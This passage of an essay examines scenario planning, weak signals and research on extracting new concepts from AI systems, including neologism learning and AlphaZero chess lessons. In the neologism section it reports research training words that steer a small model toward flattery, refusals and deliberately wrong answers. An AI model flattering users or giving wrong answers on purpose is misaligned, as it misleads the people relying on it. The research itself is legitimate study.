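The Shell story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Wack was describing his own work, and he did not compare Shell's decisions with those of other oil companies. He also wrote that the events of October convinced any managers who still had doubts, but news coverage alone could have convinced them. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, think that Shell's later scenarios had a far deeper impact than the set that anticipated the price rise, even if they were less farsighted, because senior leaders took more responsibility for them. The Oxford Futures Library's *Pierre Wack Memorial Library* claims only that Wack's work helped alert Shell's directors to possible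 reasons for the oil shocks. Wack also wasn't the first at Shell to raise the subject. Harvard Business Review dates the company's first oil-price scenarios to mid-1971, around the time he joined the team.

Any manager at Shell in 1971 had the concepts needed to understand the sentence "the price of oil will triple", but many found it hard to believe. The case therefore supports scenario planning as a remedy for inattention. It is less informative about missing concepts, although Wack did teach managers to see oil from the producers' side, and he reported that Shell companies from Finland to New Zealand knew what he meant by "the rapids", his name for the turbulent years ahead. A planner who already has a concept can spread it through a large organisation in this way.

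### The eight stages of intuitive logics

Most planners now use a more standard procedure called intuitive logics. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes its eight usual stages, following a textbook by George Cairns and George Wright. A hypothetical example shows where the procedure misses a possibility that planners have no concept for. In autumn 2019, a software company goes through the eight stages to plan for 2026. It owns a program of half a million lines in an ageing programming language.

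| Stage | What the group does | The company's answer in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chooses the issue | How and when should we replace the old program? |
| 2 | Lists the driving forces that affect it | Engineers' pay, the supply of graduates, the quality of conversion tools, the number of automatic tests, customers' demands |
| 3 | Links the forces into clusters, each leading to one outcome, without saying which way it will go | Tools and tests affect the hours of repair work, which affect how many engineer-years a conversion takes |
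| 4 | Gives each cluster its two "most extreme, yet still plausible" outcomes | A conversion takes 1 engineer-year or 5 |
| 5 | Ranks the clusters by uncertainty and impact, and keeps two | The work a conversion takes, and how many customers insist on a modern language |
| 6 | Crosses the two in a two-by-two grid | Four combinations of easy or hard conversion with many or few insistent customers |
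| 7 | Adds short descriptions to each quadrant | In "easy conversion, many insistent customers", rivals convert their programs too |
| 8 | Writes a story explaining how each quadrant came about | In one story, better tools arrive in 2023 and a large customer threatens to leave |

The group would probably have learned something from this, because engineers and salespeople rarely work out together how tests affect costs and how costs affect customers. But the procedure produces the same kind of grid that Wack had made in France and rejected as too obvious.

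Jarred Sumner's port of Bun is a rough example of such a conversion. It took him 11 days, or 0.03 engineer-years, which is about a hundredth of the three engineer-years he thought the work would take by hand ($3 \times 365 / 11 \approx 100$).

Planners first leave out the missing concept at stage 2. The engineers of 2019 could have listed "the quality of conversion tools", but hardly any of them would have thought to add a general model that works from English instructions. After stage 2, the group mostly rearranges the forces it already has. Linking two of them may suggest a new combination, as when someone thought of selling groceries at petrol stations. But nobody has to ask what is missing from the list unless the facilitator sends the group back to it.

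The second barrier comes at stage 4. "Engineer-years per conversion" was the right measure, and it would have covered Sumner's port without any new concept. But if someone in the group had proposed 0.03 engineer-years, colleagues would have asked how that could happen, and without a good answer the figure would have failed the plausibility test. The group might even have dropped the cluster at stage 5, because experienced engineers believed that rewriting a large program takes years and so might have ranked the cluster as fairly certain.

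### Probable, plausible and surprising values

Defenders of intuitive logics prefer "plausible" to "probable" at stage 4 because they think it gives people more freedom. An event can be plausible even if nothing like it has happened often enough to give it a probability. Derbyshire and colleagues doubt that the word gives people this freedom. They cite research in which people judged a story's plausibility by how well it fitted what they already knew, and a study in which participants in scenario exercises looked explicitly to the past. If they are right, asking for plausible extremes leads planners back to the past experience they wanted to get away from.

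They also think a catch-all for "other" outcomes is not enough, because a company can write "other" on its list and still be surprised. They want risk assessors to move as many possibilities as possible out of that category and consider them explicitly. To do this, they propose asking for "surprising" values instead of plausible ones, which recalls G. L. S. Shackle's use of surprise in place of probability.

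To test this, they recruited 264 native English speakers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All had a degree or equivalent, their average age was 37, and each received £3 for about 20 minutes' work. In September 2021, after a short training exercise, every participant considered how many COVID-19 deaths England would record in February 2022 and what the median UK house price would be in August 2022. For each topic, participants saw a diagram of driving forces and the figure for August 2021, which was 2,989 deaths or £264,244. They then saw two versions of the diagram, one leading to a high outcome and one to a low outcome.

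The researchers asked each person for a high value and a low value. They randomly varied one word, so that some people gave "probable" values, some "plausible" and some "surprising". Everyone saw a simple diagram for one topic and a complex diagram for the other. The main measure was the distance between the high and low values. These are the average distances, giving equal weight to the simple and complex diagrams:

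| Topic | Probable | Plausible | Surprising |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths in a month | 5,100 | 7,400 | 25,000 |
| Median house price | £75,900 | £91,500 | £193,400 |

To compare the prompts, the researchers used Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers within the groups,

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}.$$

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

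| Comparison | COVID-19 deaths | House prices |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising against probable | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Surprising against plausible | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Plausible against probable | 0.19 | 0.27 |

The choice of word accounted for about 14% of the variation in people's ranges for house prices, but only 3% for deaths. The complexity of the diagram made no significant difference for either topic.

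The house-price result is convincing. People who gave surprising values had ranges about twice as wide as those who gave plausible ones, and their ranges extended further in both directions. The result for deaths is less convincing. Answers varied so much that a few enormous ones could have produced much of the difference. With about 44 people in each combination of word and diagram, one person who wrote 800,000 would have raised that group's average by about 18,000. The reported p-value for surprising against plausible deaths is 0.030, but it seems to come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff.

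The claim that people treat "plausible" and "probable" alike also needs some qualification. The plausible range for house prices was somewhat wider than the probable range (one-tailed p = 0.039). Participants also rated how well 11 statements fitted the word they had worked with. Among those who had worked with "plausible", ratings of statements about a compelling story grouped together, separately from ratings of statements about being likely. These people seem to have distinguished a good story from a likely event, even though the numbers they gave changed little.

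In a real scenario planning exercise, people who know the subject argue in a group for several days. Derbyshire and colleagues acknowledge this and think some of the method's effect may come from the whole process. They chose a short online test because a full one would need several hundred knowledgeable people in matched teams, all working on the same problem for days.

The experiment also began after the stage at which most missing concepts get left out. The researchers had already chosen the topics, listed the driving forces and drawn the diagrams, so participants only had to supply two numbers for an outcome that already had a name. Someone given the "surprising" prompt could write 40,000 deaths but could not add a cause missing from the diagram. The researchers measured how wide the ranges were, but a wider range is not always better, since a range from zero to infinity always contains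 the truth and is useless for planning.

For the software company of 2019, the new prompt might have lowered the bottom of its range from 1 engineer-year to 0.5. That would still be more than 15 times what Sumner needed, and the company would have known no more about how he would do it. Even so, the lower figure could have been useful, because managers would have asked what they would do if conversion took much less work, and they could have answered without knowing the cause. Changing one word takes almost no effort, so companies that already use intuitive logics should probably do it.

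### Methods that try to change the frame

Some planners think the list of driving forces matters less than the assumptions that people bring to it. In *Strategic Reframing* (2016), Rafael Ramírez and Angela Wilkinson describe an approach developed at Oxford for examining those assumptions. Planners separate the people an organisation deals with directly, such as customers, suppliers and regulators, from the wider conditions it can't influence. They then write a few contrasting scenarios about those conditions, meant for a particular group of managers. The managers use each scenario as a different frame for looking back at their own organisation and asking what it is for and who matters to it. They may repeat this several times.

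Suppose our software company thinks of itself as selling engineers' time. Its planners write a scenario in which customers replace their programs as casually as they repaint an office. In that scenario, the company's code looks almost worthless because anyone can produce more of it, but its automated tests look valuable because they record what each program has to do. Sumner's port depended on this kind of asset. The managers could have recognized the tests' value in 2019 without knowing how a language model works, and it would have given them a reason to write more tests.

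The company already knew about everything in that example. Reframing gave the tests a new role, and people may form many new concepts this way. But somebody still had to think of customers who casually replace their programs, and the method does not guarantee that anyone will.

Riel Miller, an economist who led UNESCO's work on the subject, aims at something more general. He uses the term "futures literacy" for the ability to notice and vary the assumptions one makes when thinking about the future. In a futures literacy laboratory, a group takes a topic, such as the work of programmers in 2050, and goes through three phases:

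1. Participants describe the future they expect and the one they hope for. Discussing these brings out assumptions they share, perhaps that each programmer has one employer and a list of tasks.
2. The facilitators introduce an imaginary society that works on different assumptions. It is meant to be neither likely nor desirable, so participants stop asking whether they believe in it or want it. They have to work out what life there would be like.
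3. Participants return to the present and compare the two sets of assumptions. A successful group leaves with new questions rather than a forecast.

This addresses the problem of missing concepts more directly than intuitive logics does, because it challenges the list before anyone ranks its items. The laboratory's main weakness is that the facilitators have to invent the strange society, and their own concepts limit how strange it can be. Similarly, the results of the automated searches for unnamed abilities depended largely on the model that wrote the tasks.

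The evidence that Ramírez, Wilkinson and Miller offer for these methods comes mainly from case studies. One case is Rolls-Royce, which makes engines for aircraft and ships. *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that management issued five profit warnings during 2014 and 2015, the share price fell by more than half, and an activist investor bought just over 10% of the stock. In the summer of 2015, several dozen of the company's top managers learned about scenario planning on a course at Oxford. A new chief executive had arrived that July. We could not separate the effect of the scenarios on the company's later decisions from that of the new chief executive, the angry shareholders and the general sense of crisis.

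A proper experiment would be expensive because it would need about 768 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, researchers need about 64 independent results in each of two conditions. People who spend days together influence one another, so each group counts as one result. With six people in each group, 128 groups would be needed.

Researchers would also have to measure whether a method helps people form concepts that are new to them, rather than measuring the width of a range. They could pick a way of working with AI that a few engineers already use but most people have never heard of. After the exercise, they could ask participants to list ways people might work with AI, and count how many groups described the practice. Comparison groups would spend the same number of days discussing the topic without a facilitator. This could not test for concepts that are new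 to everyone, since nobody would know what to look for. But a method that fails to help people form concepts already known to others is unlikely to help them form ones that nobody has yet.

### Judging scenarios that make no prediction

Wack defended scenarios by arguing that forecasts are usually reasonably accurate, because most years resemble the last, but go wrong when a company most needs them. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast from five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Planners who follow Wack would say that accuracy is the wrong test of a scenario, and Harvard Business Review (2013) likewise holds that Shell-style planning has never really been about prediction.

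Critics can fairly object that scenarios without probabilities are hard to fault, since later events will probably resemble one of a planning team's four contrasting stories. A company also can't divide a budget among four stories without deciding how much weight each deserves. Wack made some of these judgments himself. In 1972 he considered a disruption the most likely outcome, and by 1973 he was certain of it. His conviction probably contributed more to the usefulness of his scenarios than the number of alternatives did.

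A well-told story can also seem more likely than it is. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in the 1970s that people judge an event's probability partly by the plausibility of the scenarios that come to mind. But each added step makes a story less probable. A scenario with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, has only about an 11% chance of happening in full ($0.8^{10}$).

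A more practical complaint, made in strategy+business, is that most companies that write scenarios, Shell included, find it difficult to turn them into decisions. Schoemaker and Phadnis don't dispute this, but they blame the way companies use the method. At Shell, support from senior leaders was not enough, and scenario planning became established only after training, coordination and a redesign of the whole planning system. The version of their article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East compares a well-prepared company to an airline that flies a twin-engine plane on a slightly longer route so that it always stays within reach of an airport. The pilots can then land after an engine failure without having to know in advance which engine will fail or why.

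I think the best argument for scenarios when concepts are missing is that rehearsing a change's effects may help even if planners don't foresee its cause. For example, a company that has rehearsed a sudden fall in the cost of its main product may cope better when the cost falls for a reason nobody at the rehearsal imagined. The rehearsal helps only if the unexpected change has effects like those the company rehearsed.

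### Scenarios for artificial general intelligence

In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues at RAND reviewed methods for forecasting artificial general intelligence. They focused on surveys, prediction markets, and models of computing power and trends, and treated scenario planning as a complement. They think stories and simulations may be especially useful for imagining breaks from a trend. One of their examples is science fiction, whose writers explored cyberspace and the attention economy before either existed. As with Mendeleev's predicted elements, counting only the successes makes the record look better.

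Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to pick a date and plan around it. Planners should choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially ones nobody has prepared for. They should also ask conditional questions, such as how the pace of AI progress would change under a different investment policy, because a 20% chance of an event doesn't by itself show a minister whether a particular decision would change that chance. This advice is sensible, but the word "plausible" made little difference in the experiment. Planners might get a wider set of scenarios by first asking for ones that would surprise them.

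The review sorts experts by their answers to three questions: whether today's methods will reach general intelligence if companies keep scaling them up, how quickly the results will spread through the economy, and how quickly AI will improve after it reaches human level. It gives two main answers to the first question, two to the second and three to the third, which makes 12 combinations, but its summary table has only four rows. No row covers a future in which AI needs a fundamentally new method, somebody finds one, and AI then improves very quickly. Sarma and colleagues present the rows as simplified types and expect many experts to fall between them, but planners who build one scenario per row would miss that combination. Sarma and colleagues also chose to leave largely undeveloped a future of long stagnation, in which investment and progress dry up.

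The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027*, belongs to the first row, in which today's methods are enough and AI soon speeds up its own development. According to the review, it is the most detailed public account of that position. In late 2025, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. Readers who had treated the scenario as a forecast would have had to change their plans, but those who had used it to find weak points in their plans could have kept most of their conclusions.

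All 12 combinations describe how capable AI systems will become and how fast things will change. A planner could write a detailed story for each without considering any new way for people and AI systems to work together. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' advice changed dramatically with how they defined artificial general intelligence and how much time they thought they had, so there was much to disagree about even with familiar concepts.

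Large language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and the researchers then checked and revised it. They watched for blind spots that the models might share and saw no sign that the models' errors biased the analysis in one direction. This is reassuring about errors, which people can check against a source, but not about ideas missing from both the models' training data and the researchers' own thinking, because there is nothing to check.

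Sarma and colleagues suspect that more data may not settle some of these disputes. They compare the field to what Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigm science, in which researchers disagree even about what counts as evidence. They suggest that it may need a conceptual breakthrough that changes the question. If so, some of the axes planners now use to build AI scenarios will look as odd to later readers as counting the Sun among the planets does today.

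## Making new concepts for what AI systems do

Scenario planners have to build their grids from axes that somebody has already thought of. New axes might be found inside AI systems. If a program can do something for which people have no concept, researchers may be able to extract the concept from the program and teach it to people. Some have tried this by adding words to language models, and others by turning a chess program's calculations into lessons for grandmasters.

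### The case for new words

In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a match of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised both the commentators and Lee, and it went on to win. For Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, the move suggests that machines form concepts that people don't have. Their argument has four steps:

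1. People and machines form different concepts, even where they seem to share one.
2. To understand or control a machine, people have to teach it their concepts and learn its concepts.
3. Existing words already stand for human concepts, so using them for a machine's concepts hides the differences.
4. People should therefore coin neologisms, new words for the machine's concepts and for human concepts that the machine hasn't properly learned.

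They take the first step as a premise. Their example for the third is a unit in a neural network whose activity roughly matched whether a text was positive or negative. Researchers at OpenAI called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded readers that the unit probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has checked.

Hewitt and colleagues also think that the need for a usable word helps researchers choose how much detail to aim for. A word for the exact positions of the chairs around one table would hardly ever be useful, while "thing" conveys almost nothing. "Doomscroll" falls between the two. A successful word must also name a concept that the learner can grasp.

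### Two objections

One objection is that the difference will vanish as models grow. Thomas McGrath and colleagues provided some evidence for this in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). They found many human chess concepts in the network of AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess only by playing itself.

Hewitt and colleagues reply that machines are on course to outperform people, which will widen the gap. The objection also has a logical weakness, because a growing overlap between human and machine concepts doesn't mean that machines have fewer concepts of their own. A model can learn more human concepts while also forming more that people lack. But the reply is flawed too, because superhuman results alone don't prove that a program has new concepts. A pocket calculator multiplies better than anyone alive without any concept that people lack. Researchers need other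 evidence that a superhuman program has new concepts.

The other objection is that existing words are enough if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long description may be possible for any concept, but argue that it would be too clumsy to use. Someone who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would struggle to come up with "houseboat" or "courthouse".

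This is a good argument for coining words, but a weaker one than the paper's title suggests. If people can already describe a capacity without a name, a new word only saves time. A word alone doesn't help people who haven't learned the concept; students who hear "mass" for the first time, for example, still need to be taught what it is.

### Adding one word to a language model

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught new words to Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, by training a single embedding:

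1. They added a word to the model's vocabulary and gave it the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single".
2. They took 700 questions, added "Give me a … answer" with the new word in the gap, and paired each with answers that showed the concept and ordinary answers that didn't. With three samples per question, this made 2,100 examples.
3. They froze the rest of the model and adjusted only the new embedding, so that the first kind of answer became more likely.
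4. They asked the model what the word meant, either by requesting synonyms or with a questionnaire of 12 questions. A larger model condensed the questionnaire answers into one instruction.
5. They put the synonym or instruction into a prompt in place of the new word, and measured whether the answers changed in the same way.

For the third step, let $\Delta_c$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the answer that shows the concept, and $\Delta_r$ the same for the ordinary answer. Training reduces

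$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big) - \log \sigma(\beta \Delta_c),$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the differences count. The first term falls when the desired answer gains on the ordinary one. The second falls when the desired answer becomes more likely in absolute terms.

The researchers scored each result by how much of the gap it closed between the model's usual answers and the examples. For instance, Gemma's usual answers averaged 787 words, and the examples of short answers averaged 90. A score above 100% means the model went further than the examples.

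| Concept | New word | Model's long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions worked surprisingly well, given that nobody had trained the model to describe the words. But the test checks only a description's effect, and a description can have the right effect without having the right meaning. The examples of wrong answers were factually incorrect, but the model described them as random words or strings of characters, misspellings, or refusals. Such answers are also wrong, which may be why the description scored 127%, but it would give a reader a mistaken idea of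 what the word stood for.

All seven concepts also began as English instructions, such as "Flatter the user in your answer as much as possible." When an instruction already exists, a new word may add little. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two words on another small model, Mistral 7B. For short answers, the word closed 95.5% of the gap and the plain instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the instruction did better, at 86% compared with 69% for the word. When they used both words together, the score for answers suited to children fell to 23%.

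One of the concepts in the October 2025 paper was harder to request in English. The researchers trained a word for answers that a larger model, Gemini, would consider more probable than a reference answer. People can understand that definition, but they can't tell whether an answer meets it by reading the answer. The new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when examples were put in the prompt instead. The comparison was uneven because the prompt contained only five examples, while the training data contained hundreds. Larger models also learn more from a prompt. Given ten examples each of some simpler concepts, Gemma closed 46% of the gap on average and Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96%.

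### Synonyms that only machines use

Hewitt and colleagues trained Gemma on a new word meaning "one-sentence", then asked it for synonyms. Gemma's reply described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and one of the suggested synonyms was "lack". When the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that seems unrelated in meaning to human readers but has a consistent effect on models.

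Some of the other odd synonyms seem to come from the words whose embeddings were used as starting points. The word for short answers started from the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and Gemma offered "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". Training had apparently not moved the embeddings far enough to change how the model described them.

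When Park and colleagues asked their model about childlike answers, it made up words, including "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". They suspect these were failed attempts to write the trained word. A strange word from a model is therefore weak evidence of a strange concept. A familiar word can also mislead. Someone who read "lack" in a model's account of its own behaviour would probably not guess that it meant brevity.

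Researchers have since put trained words to other uses. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) tie some kinds of harmful behaviour to a word that users can't type, with mixed results.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts without starting from an English instruction. They note that a program may be superhuman because of its computing power alone, but they were looking for the two other possible causes they list: new ways of reasoning over what people already know, and knowledge that people lack.

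They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, enough for the stronger one to score about 61% against the weaker. In each position, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers recorded the activity in its network along the chosen continuation, $z_t^+$, and along worse ones, $z_t^-$. They then searched for a list of numbers v, with as many zeros as possible, such that

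$$v \cdot z_t^+ \;\geq\; v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every move } t.$$

The search has to exclude a list v of all zeros, which would meet the condition without meaning anything. Each remaining v is a candidate concept, something more present when AlphaZero follows its plan than when it doesn't. Other positions in which the same v separates good plans from bad ones serve as examples of the concept.

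Most candidates were useless, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. One filter tested whether a concept was teachable. The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the example positions, trained it on some of the examples, and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The researchers tested for novelty by comparing AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. In one late layer of the network, AlphaZero's games produced activity in 8,269 independent directions and the human games in 7,857, about 5% fewer. The researchers kept a concept only if they could rebuild v more accurately from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from the same number of directions in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

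Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts that remained. Each got three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They first worked on puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally worked on new ones. Nobody described the concepts in words or told them which puzzles shared a concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

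| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance exposed Black's king, which later allowed White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster's score on puzzles for this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. Schut and colleagues try to describe the idea but admit that their words may not capture it, and suggest that a truly new concept may need a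 new term.

The scores are encouraging but come from only four people. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That error looks too small, because the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32 for whole-number changes with this pattern. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still some evidence of improvement, but much less than the published figure implies.

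The study also had no control group of grandmasters, although the researchers did compare the early version of AlphaZero with a copy trained on random positions, which learned more slowly. The grandmasters may simply have learned that the answers to these puzzles tend to be counterintuitive. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players at this level already look for moves that aren't obvious. A larger study could teach each player one concept, then test them on that concept and another. If they improved equally on both, they would have learned something general about AlphaZero's style.

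### What a forecaster gains

A grandmaster who has learned one of these concepts can use it to ask forecasting questions that she couldn't have asked before, such as how many of the world's top 20 players will use the idea in a tournament in 2028. But AlphaZero was already playing this way before anybody looked for the concepts. The method relies on the activity of an existing network, so it can't be applied to a system that nobody has built yet.

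A company that studied an unreleased model might discover a new concept months before its customers did, but it would not have predicted the concept.

The company could also run the same search on every new version and count how many concepts passed both filters. A forecaster could predict next year's count without knowing any of the concepts, although the count would depend heavily on where the company set the filters.

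New concepts are harder to make for capacities that people and AI systems have only together. Jarred Sumner's port of Bun depended in large part on how he arranged the work, which a search of the model's network would probably have missed. Neologism learning needs examples that show the concept and examples that don't, and whoever sorts them usually needs to have the concept already.

The word for answers that Gemini finds probable suggests a way around this, because a computer sorted the answers by measuring something. A company could also use measurements to sort records of its staff's work with AI, separating projects that finished far sooner than expected from similar projects that didn't. It could train a word on the difference and ask the model to describe it, then give the description to half of a group of other employees and see whether they worked faster than the rest. This might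 well fail, since the word could come to mean "easy project" or "experienced engineer". But it would at least test the description on the people who have to understand it.

### Whether AI systems can supply the missing idea

Forecasters might instead ask an AI system to think of the possibilities they have missed. The system would then have to notice that something needs a new word, which is much harder than coining one. Models can coin words. *KoAGE* (2026), a test of language models on new Korean words, found that a model working alone formed words by the same mechanism as people in 82% of cases, though it rarely produced the word that people had adopted.

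The best evidence that AI systems can judge unfamiliar ideas comes from a forecasting tournament in the draft paper *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026). The researchers chose 30 technology projects that were raising money from the public on Kickstarter. All had launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have read about the results. Each forecaster read anonymous summaries of about 500 words and predicted which projects would raise the most. The language models compared every pair of projects in both orders, for a total of $30 \times 29 = 870$ comparisons. A group of 346 managers divided the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects on paper while being filmed. The researchers published the predictions before the outcomes were known.

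In the table, a rank correlation of 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance. The last column shows the money raised by a forecaster's top five as a fraction of the money raised by the actual top five.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | More than 83% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
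| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% | Less than 50% |

The models were clearly better than the managers at ranking the whole list (p = 0.001). The lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and luck probably helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, since it was the best of about 20 models. The managers did about as well as the leading models at finding the biggest successes. Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. In a second round with 26 projects, the models' correlations were somewhat lower, and no people took part.

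Csaszar and colleagues also set out the sceptics' case. Teppo Felin and Todd Zenger argue that good strategy comes from new theories about which facts matter. On this view, a model trained on existing text can recombine what people have written but can't originate such a theory. Csaszar and colleagues accept that the tournament doesn't settle this, because it tested only evaluation. The organisers supplied the 30 projects and the question, so nobody had to propose a new project or suggest that money raised was the wrong thing to predict.

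Success at evaluation could still partly carry over. A model that can tell which of two unfamiliar products people will pay for might also pick out the few ideas worth considering from a long machine-made list of future capacities. The main reason for doubt is that a new way of working may resemble nothing in the training data, whereas a new gadget on Kickstarter resembles thousands of earlier ones. The skill may also be narrow, since Claude models did well on most common benchmarks but ranked near the bottom of the language models here.

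Finding a missing idea also requires variety, which helped little in the tournament. Most of the GPT-5 models ranked the projects in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between them, so asking several of them for ideas may be little better than asking one. A single model can also repeat itself. In Hewitt and colleagues' position paper, a version of Gemma guessed a number from 1 to 9 and nearly always chose 5 or 7. Even after 100 guesses, it had only about a 20% chance of having found the right number, while random guessing reaches 69% after ten. A new word trained to mean "different from the last answer" made its guesses much more varied. But the nine possible answers were known in advance, and a model that varies its answers more may only list more ideas people already have.

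A company could test this on its own lists. Before its next release, it could ask several models and several groups of staff to each list 50 likely uses, then seal the lists. A year later, a panel of engineers would name the most important new use, and the company would check which lists included it. The test has to be about future uses, as the tournament was about future events, because a model asked today to imagine the surprises of 2025 may already have read about them.

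## Watching and preparing for capacities that cannot be listed

Even if the most important new use is missing from every sealed list, someone may notice it while few people know about it. The company may also have staff and money ready that would help no matter what the use is. Planners have worked on both noticing new developments early and preparing for unknown ones since the 1970s, mostly without AI in mind.

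### Weak signals and the filters that remove them

The management scholar Igor Ansoff took up the subject after the 1973 oil crisis. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975), he pointed out that most of the firms the crisis caught out had modern forecasting and planning systems. People had blamed earlier corporate surprises on the lack of such systems. Ansoff wanted firms to respond to weak signals, which are early and ambiguous signs of a change that does not yet fit an established category, because a firm that waits until it understands a threat may have no time left to act. The size of the response would depend on the quality of the information. With only a vague report, a firm might avoid signing a ten-year contract and ask somebody to follow the matter, then commit more as the information improved.

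Holopainen and Toivonen, in *Weak signals*, note that the concept of a weak signal originally lacked an accurate definition. The French planner Michel Godet later defined it as a change that people can hardly perceive now but that will become a strong trend. By that definition, nobody can tell a weak signal from noise until the trend arrives. Ahlqvist and Uotila (2020), in *Contextualising weak signals*, also object that treating a signal as an embryo that grows into a trend leaves out the observer's position. An engineer who already works in a new way sees it as her ordinary job rather than as a signal.

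Ansoff described three filters that a signal has to pass before an organisation acts on it. The surveillance filter is how the organisation collects information, so a company whose staff read only about programming languages will miss news about language models. The mentality filter is the set of beliefs that managers use to judge what they read. The power filter operates when managers ignore or delay news that would make them less important if it were true. For example, the head of a 50-person maintenance department has little reason to pass on a report that five people could do the work.

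Ilmola and Kuusi (2006), in *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight*, observed some of this at an international energy company in 2004. Of the 170 managers and experts invited, 130 sent in 342 observations about the business environment. The invited staff then rated a random selection of these observations for relevance to the company's future. Ilmola and Kuusi looked for observations with a low average rating and a lot of disagreement. Suppose ten people rate two observations from 0 to 10. If all ten give the first a 2, its average is 2 and its standard deviation is 0. If nine give the second a 1 and one gives it a 10, its average is 1.9 but its standard deviation is 2.7. A company that ranked by average would drop both, although one person thinks the second is extremely important and may have a good reason.

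Different groups of staff then used the weak signals to describe possible futures. People who worked alone through a website covered an average of 8.7 issues per description, and about 40% of their ideas were radical. A group that met for one workshop covered an average of 6.3 issues, and only one of its six descriptions was radical. A group that met for two workshops covered four. Its members deleted the parts that didn't fit and kept the four most predictable descriptions for further analysis.

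The groups had somewhat different tasks, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from talking face to face. "Radical" meant only that an idea was hard to predict, and nobody checked which ideas came true. Still, deleting whatever doesn't fit is a bad way for a group to look for something new.

Some managers try to compensate for their own perceptual filters. Van Veen, Ortt and Badke-Schaub (2019), in *Compensating for perceptual filters in weak signal assessments*, interviewed 13 top managers of leading Dutch companies. Some put off judging an odd piece of news until they had discussed it with very different people, and some deliberately looked for news that contradicted their own picture of the business. These habits are sensible and take little effort, but the interviews are weak evidence that they work. The researchers asked each manager about information that had led to a new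 initiative, which leaves out signals the managers missed, and they interviewed nobody from less successful companies.

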